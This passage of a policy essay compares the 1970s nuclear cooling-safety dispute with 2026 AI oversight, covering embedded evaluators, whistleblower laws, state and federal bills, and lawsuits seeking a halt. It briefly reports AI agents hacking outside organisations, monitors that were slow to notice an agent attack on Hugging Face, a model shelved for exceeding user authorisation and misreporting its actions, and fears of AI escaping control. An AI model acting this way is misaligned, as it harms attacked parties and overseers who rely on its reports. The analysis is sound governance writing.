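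Anthropic has also brought in Accenture, a consulting firm that sells AI services to businesses and governments. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their partnership could solve the staff shortage, which METR cannot solve alone. But a large consultancy has more commercial reasons than a small nonprofit to stay on good terms with an AI company.

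Anthropic acknowledges that there are no agreed standards for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or how they should be funded. It aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says access isn't the only gap. According to EconoTimes, she thinks that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require a copy of the model itself.

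### What insiders can say

Readers can rarely tell from a document which of its numbers people trust. At the cooling hearing, critics could ask witnesses this and get the answer on a public record. AI evaluators can ask too, but the company decides whom they may ask and what they may repeat.

METR's fifteen or so interviews at Anthropic were a substantial start. NPR quotes Von Arx as saying that such interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots." At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only with staff whom the company has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, which an employee with a complaint about management is unlikely to want. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something,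 Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Employees who report dangers outside the company have some legal protection. California's advanced AI law, SB 53, in effect since January 2026, bars developers from punishing staff responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report certain dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person who used it what they are doing about the report.

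SB 53 does not create a right to disclose information to a newspaper or an outside researcher. Its protections are for employees, so they probably do not cover a METR evaluator who works at Anthropic but is not on its payroll.

The European Union's protection is broader in both respects. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The directive protects contractors as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if they first reported to the authorities and got no adequate response in time, or if they had good reason to fear retaliation or imminent danger to the public. But it may not protect somebody who thinks a company is being reckless but isn't breaking any rule. Neither law gives outside researchers a way to obtain the documents behind a complaint.

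Some people have resigned instead. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports the resignation, and also that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but judged current models to be low-risk. This was Hubinger's personal estimate, not a company reply, but it suggests that Coxon's fears were not unusual inside Anthropic, though the two apparently disagreed about what a worried person should do.

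By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit too, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). Robinson was very well placed to know how the company turned its safety evidence into public documents, but outsiders cannot test his claim about its culture. Carl Hocevar's 1974 resignation letter was easier to check because he named the computer methods he distrusted. Employees who leave AI companies may know equally specific things, but confidentiality agreements can make it hard to publish them.

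On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an article titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There is a reasonable case for leaving. Careful staff make a company's products more acceptable to customers and regulators, and their presence lets the company say that experts are looking after safety. Many also hold shares that gain value as the company does. Henry Kendall had come to a similar view of insiders' influence after advising the Pentagon.

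The case for staying is that much safety work can only be done inside the company. Staff can test unreleased models and object before a launch. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved one model in September after internal safety tests. People who leave lose access at once, and what they know goes out of date within months because the field moves so fast. The company can also replace them with someone less concerned about safety.

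Embedded evaluators somewhat strengthen the case for staying at a company, because an employee can now raise a doubt with an outsider without resigning, at least at Anthropic and within limits at OpenAI. The evaluators also depend on such employees, because if everyone who worried about safety took Bengio's advice, METR would still have desks at Anthropic but fewer people there to tell it where to look.

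## Where AI safety critics can force an answer

UCS could make the AEC answer because nobody could run a nuclear plant without a licence, and a licensing board with doubts could delay a plant by not deciding, as the Indian Point II board did in December 1971. No American law requires a company to get a licence before it releases an AI model. If officials do nothing, the company can release it, so a critic has to persuade someone to step in and usually has no right to be heard.

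| Forum | Status | Can outsiders question company witnesses? | Can they get internal documents? | Can they delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC cooling hearing | 1972–73 | Yes | Yes, many | Not there, but licensing boards could |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No, only what companies publish | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No | No, only what companies publish | No |
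| EU AI Act | Enforceable against large models since August 2026 | No | No, but the European Commission can | No, but the Commission can restrict a model |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No | No | No |
| Three bills in Congress | Proposed | No known right | No known right | No, but the government could |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | Filed November 2026 | Yes, if the case goes forward | Yes, if the case goes forward | Only if a judge orders it |

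### Laws that make companies publish

SB 53, the California law that protects some whistleblowers, puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

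The most promising part for critics is the penalty of up to $1 million for a company that does not follow its own framework. But only the attorney general can sue, so a critic who finds a breach can do no more than report it. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so AI critics cannot use it to get them, as nuclear critics used the equivalent federal law to get the AEC's unpublished accident study.

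The company also writes the framework, and can revise it provided it publishes the change and a reason within 30 days. Under a comparable AEC rule, Boston Edison would have chosen the temperature limit for its Pilgrim reactor and been penalised only for exceeding it.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and give companies 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden companies to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the only part of the bill that could have stopped a release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's, without that ban.

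The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand documents from the developers of the largest models, test the models itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. Outsiders do not see what the Commission collects, but a panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model, so a researcher with good evidence can try to persuade the panel to send one. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

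### What Congress might add

The US federal government relies mostly on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord had no timetable, but the White House announced one in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and to set control standards and hold board reviews in January. Having deadlines is an improvement, but the auditors will work for the companies they audit.

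Three bills would replace promises with powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have somebody evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in who does the testing and how much a company has to prove:

- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
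- The MONITOR Act also relies on such organisations, but a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any use, internal or external, against standards that the government sets.

Hashim and colleagues mention nothing in the bills that would let outsiders question a company at a hearing or see its files. Critics would still gain a good deal from having a federal agency make decisions. An agency that sets binding rules normally has to publish a draft, take comments and respond to the serious ones, and affected people can sue if it ignores important evidence. The public can also request its records, though the agency can withhold trade secrets.

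MONITOR comes closest to what UCS had, because a company would need the government's approval. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles releases. Critics have a reason to want it in law, since they have even less influence over an informal approval than over a formal one. How much they gained would depend on whether the agency had to give reasons, and to whom.

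The SAFE AI Act would give critics a different way to force an answer, by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Anyone who sues over such an action can normally demand the company's records and question its staff under oath, but only after somebody has been harmed. Another weakness is that most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost at once.

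Congress can also question AI companies and their suppliers, and unlike the British committee that asked Anthropic for METR's redacted evidence, a congressional committee can compel an answer by subpoena. In early December, members of both parties questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, about chips reaching China, and they were considering subpoenas for Nvidia's board. Outsiders cannot ask the questions themselves, but they can brief the members who do. Critics of the reactor risk study got results through Morris Udall in much the same way. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the Democrats who won back Congress in November are stressing the need to regulate AI.

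### Suing for a halt

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from building more advanced AI. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want one order barring the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing, and another barring them from letting AI independently carry out or direct research into more capable systems.

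The lawsuit is the only current American forum in the table where critics might get anything like the questioning of 1972. In a California civil case, a plaintiff can demand documents and take sworn testimony before trial, though defendants often ask the judge to postpone this until they have tried to get the case dismissed. A judge can also seal commercially sensitive material, so the nonprofits' lawyers might learn a great deal that they could not publish.

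The case has to survive long enough for that. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices, which lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property. One of them, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, says it diverted resources from other work to deal with AI risks. The California Supreme Court accepted a loss of that kind in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, so the argument is plausible. But California judges can decline such cases when deciding them would mean setting complex economic policy, and freezing a whole industry fits that description. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue before a disaster.

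The plaintiffs' evidence is uneven. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' chief executives at length, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. These are striking things for a company to say about its own product, but Amodei was talking about AI in general, and his estimate does not show that OpenAI's or Google's next model is dangerous.

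The incidents they describe are better evidence. They say hundreds of AI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI took days to notice. If a court let them ask what OpenAI's monitors had recorded and who was reading the records, they could use one failure to find out how much the company knew about its own safety systems, as CNI did with the semiscale tests.

State governments are better placed to sue than nonprofits, because an attorney general does not have to show a personal loss. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety, then asked a judge in September to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states filed coordinated suits in October, and *Another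 Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) traces them to the same outside lawyers. Those states want a court order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

Florida's motion could not have caused OpenAI to pause training its most capable models. OpenAI mentioned the pause in its response to the motion, but its statement in Wheatley (2026), *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*, shows that it had announced the pause the previous Friday. The lawsuit was already under way and may have been one of several pressures on OpenAI to pause.

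### Why 2,200°F was easy to argue about

The AEC's temperature limit gave critics a specific number to challenge. It applied to every plant and was tied to a particular failure, brittle cladding. Any laboratory with a furnace could test it, as Oak Ridge and several manufacturers did. UCS had no furnace, but it could cite someone else's result and ask why the limit was higher.

The few numbers in AI law mostly determine who must comply. California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training, for example, determines which companies must publish a framework, but a model just under the threshold may be more dangerous than one just over it.

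The closest equivalents to the AEC's limit are in the AI companies' own safety frameworks. Each company sets capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous, and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI rated a model "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody can measure that directly, so staff run tests that seem relevant and judge what the results imply.

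Anthropic came nearer to a number in October 2024. One of its thresholds concerned AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. The company measured progress by "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it, and estimated that this had been growing about 35-fold a year. The threshold was two years of such progress in one:

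35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000-fold in a year

An outsider can question whether 35 is the right baseline and why the limit doubles it instead of adding half. But measuring progress against the limit is much harder than heating a tube. METR's estimate for Anthropic, which used a different measure and a later baseline, was that progress had roughly doubled, with factors of 1.3 and 3 both plausible. If that range applied here, growth would be between about 100-fold (35^1.3) and 43,000-fold (35^3). The limit is inside that range, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether Anthropic had passed it. The company owns most of the data that might settle the matter, and it has revised its policy several times since.

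Companies also give their models overall risk ratings, such as "low". Such a rating resembles the AEC's "reasonable assurance" more than its temperature limit, because it is a judgement. A critic can attack the reasons for it but cannot show that the model exceeds a numerical limit.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, suggests that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and then make most decisions by capability, because estimates of risk are still too unreliable. The AEC had also set limits on something it could calculate, the state of the cladding, instead of the chance of a disaster. But it never said what chance of a disaster was acceptable, which made it hard to tell whether the limits were strict enough. A company that published its acceptable risk would give critics a standard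 to judge its thresholds against, which the AEC did not.

### OpenAI's own bar

OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows how a company standard works when nobody outside can enforce it. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what users had authorised and whether it reported its actions accurately. OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

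This is real evidence that internal standards can stop a product, since cancelling a launch costs money and embarrasses the company. UCS never got this kind of result, as the AEC never withheld a licence at its request. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide.

Jackson is right, largely regardless of whether OpenAI can be trusted, because a critic who thought the bar was too low would have had no effective way to challenge it. If OpenAI had released the model anyway, the critic could have complained to California's attorney general, but only that the company had broken its own framework. Comparison with the previous model is also a weak standard by itself, because if the first model in a series was too dangerous, each later one could be no worse than the last and still be too dangerous.

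### Borrowing from nuclear regulation

Some researchers want AI regulators to copy the principle UCS appealed to. In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues draw on nuclear safety and other high-risk fields to argue that AI developers should have to show that they are keeping risks below limits set by a regulator. Critics would then no longer have to prove that a model is dangerous. Neither Wasil's group nor Koessler's discusses the emergency cooling dispute. Both focus on how a regulator should judge evidence, while the UCS case also raises the question of who may challenge that judgement.

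The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical of this approach. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that limits on who can build powerful AI would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also think such limits would concentrate the technology in a few companies, so one failure could do more damage. They would rather strengthen defences wherever people might misuse AI.

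Their first objection is serious, because somebody can copy a published model in an afternoon without being noticed, which is impossible with a reactor. It is less persuasive about the most advanced models, which a handful of companies train in very large data centres. The speed of AI development is a bigger problem for the analogy. The AEC took two and a half years to get from the interim criteria to the final rule, which was workable because reactor designs changed little between 1971 and 1973. An AI rule that took as long would describe models that nobody used any more. A regulator could partly avoid this by limiting harmful behaviour instead of regulating particular designs, as the AEC did when it regulated the temperature of the fuel and left the pumps to the manufacturers.

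### Repair the rule or stop the work

In 1971 UCS asked for better criteria and a halt to new licences. It got part of what it wanted on the criteria, but no halt. AI critics have split between the same two demands. The nonprofits in San Francisco want a freeze, and a campaign called Team Human wants an international agreement to slow AI down. Stanciuc (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, while Senators Kennedy and Josh Hawley have proposed narrower safety bills. In September senators expected none of these proposals to advance.

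The case for demanding a repair is that it requires less proof than demanding a halt. A critic who shows that one test misses deception, or that one threshold is too vague, has a useful result even if the model turns out to be harmless. Officials can accept the point without giving up the industry, as the AEC's staff did with swollen fuel tubes. A critic who demands a halt has to show that continuing is worse than stopping, and the AEC could always answer that none of its doubting experts wanted to stop.

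But critics need an existing rule to repair. The AEC had one in 1971, while American AI critics mostly have to work with documents that companies wrote for themselves. Correcting those documents may make the companies look better regulated than they are. Repair also depends on having time to learn from mistakes. A cooling failure at one reactor would have been a local disaster, after which the country could have shut the others down. If an AI system escaped human control altogether, as supporters of a freeze fear, there might be no second chance. That argument is valid, but its strength depends on how likely such an escape is, which the two sides dispute.

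A freeze is also hard to define. The nonprofits' proposed order depends on whether a new system is "more capable" than an old one, but a model may be better at programming, worse at history and much less likely to deceive its users. The order would also bind only five developer groups, while their competitors in China and elsewhere carried on.

The companies could agree to slow down, but this carries a legal risk. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued four of them over such an agreement, calling it an illegal restraint of competition. A government order would probably protect the companies better than a private agreement.

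Regulators can also choose something between a halt and no restriction, as the AEC did in 1971 when it made some owners run their reactors at reduced power. Under the SAFE AI Act, a regulator could similarly require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Companies would advance more slowly than they wanted without having to stop, and the regulator could loosen or tighten the limits as evidence arrived. The regulator would need a credible way to measure capability, but critics could at least argue about a specific number. Florida's request for no new models without independent oversight is a broadly similar measure, a conditional halt.

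The more extreme demand can still help the moderate one, as CNI's talk of a moratorium helped the AEC staff's 2,200°F limit. It can also backfire if officials start treating every critic as an opponent of the technology and stop reading the technical objections.

### Delay, and who can afford the process

Delay can also cause deaths. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. This figure covers the whole world over four decades, so it can't show how many deaths the moratorium UCS demanded in 1971 would have caused. But the moratorium would have meant burning more coal and oil while LOFT was unfinished, and UCS's July 1971 report is usually remembered for the risk of running reactors,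 not the risk of delaying them.

Nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI yet. Holding back a model stops people from using it to find drugs or repair faulty software, but it also stops them from using it to attack that software, and the same model is often good at both repair and attack. The harm done by waiting therefore depends on what the model does and who would get it. This is an argument for holding back particular models, for stated reasons, rather than stopping all of them.

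The other objection is that a burdensome process suits large firms, as the cooling hearing suited the manufacturers and utilities. A licence that takes a year and a team of specialists to obtain would inconvenience Google but might put a start-up out of business. California sensibly reserved the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though a small company could still build something dangerous.

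However, large firms do not always want heavy rules. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model. A company with Anthropic's resources can help write the rule before any hearing begins. In 1972 the manufacturers at least had to argue for 2,700°F on the record, where CNI could question them.
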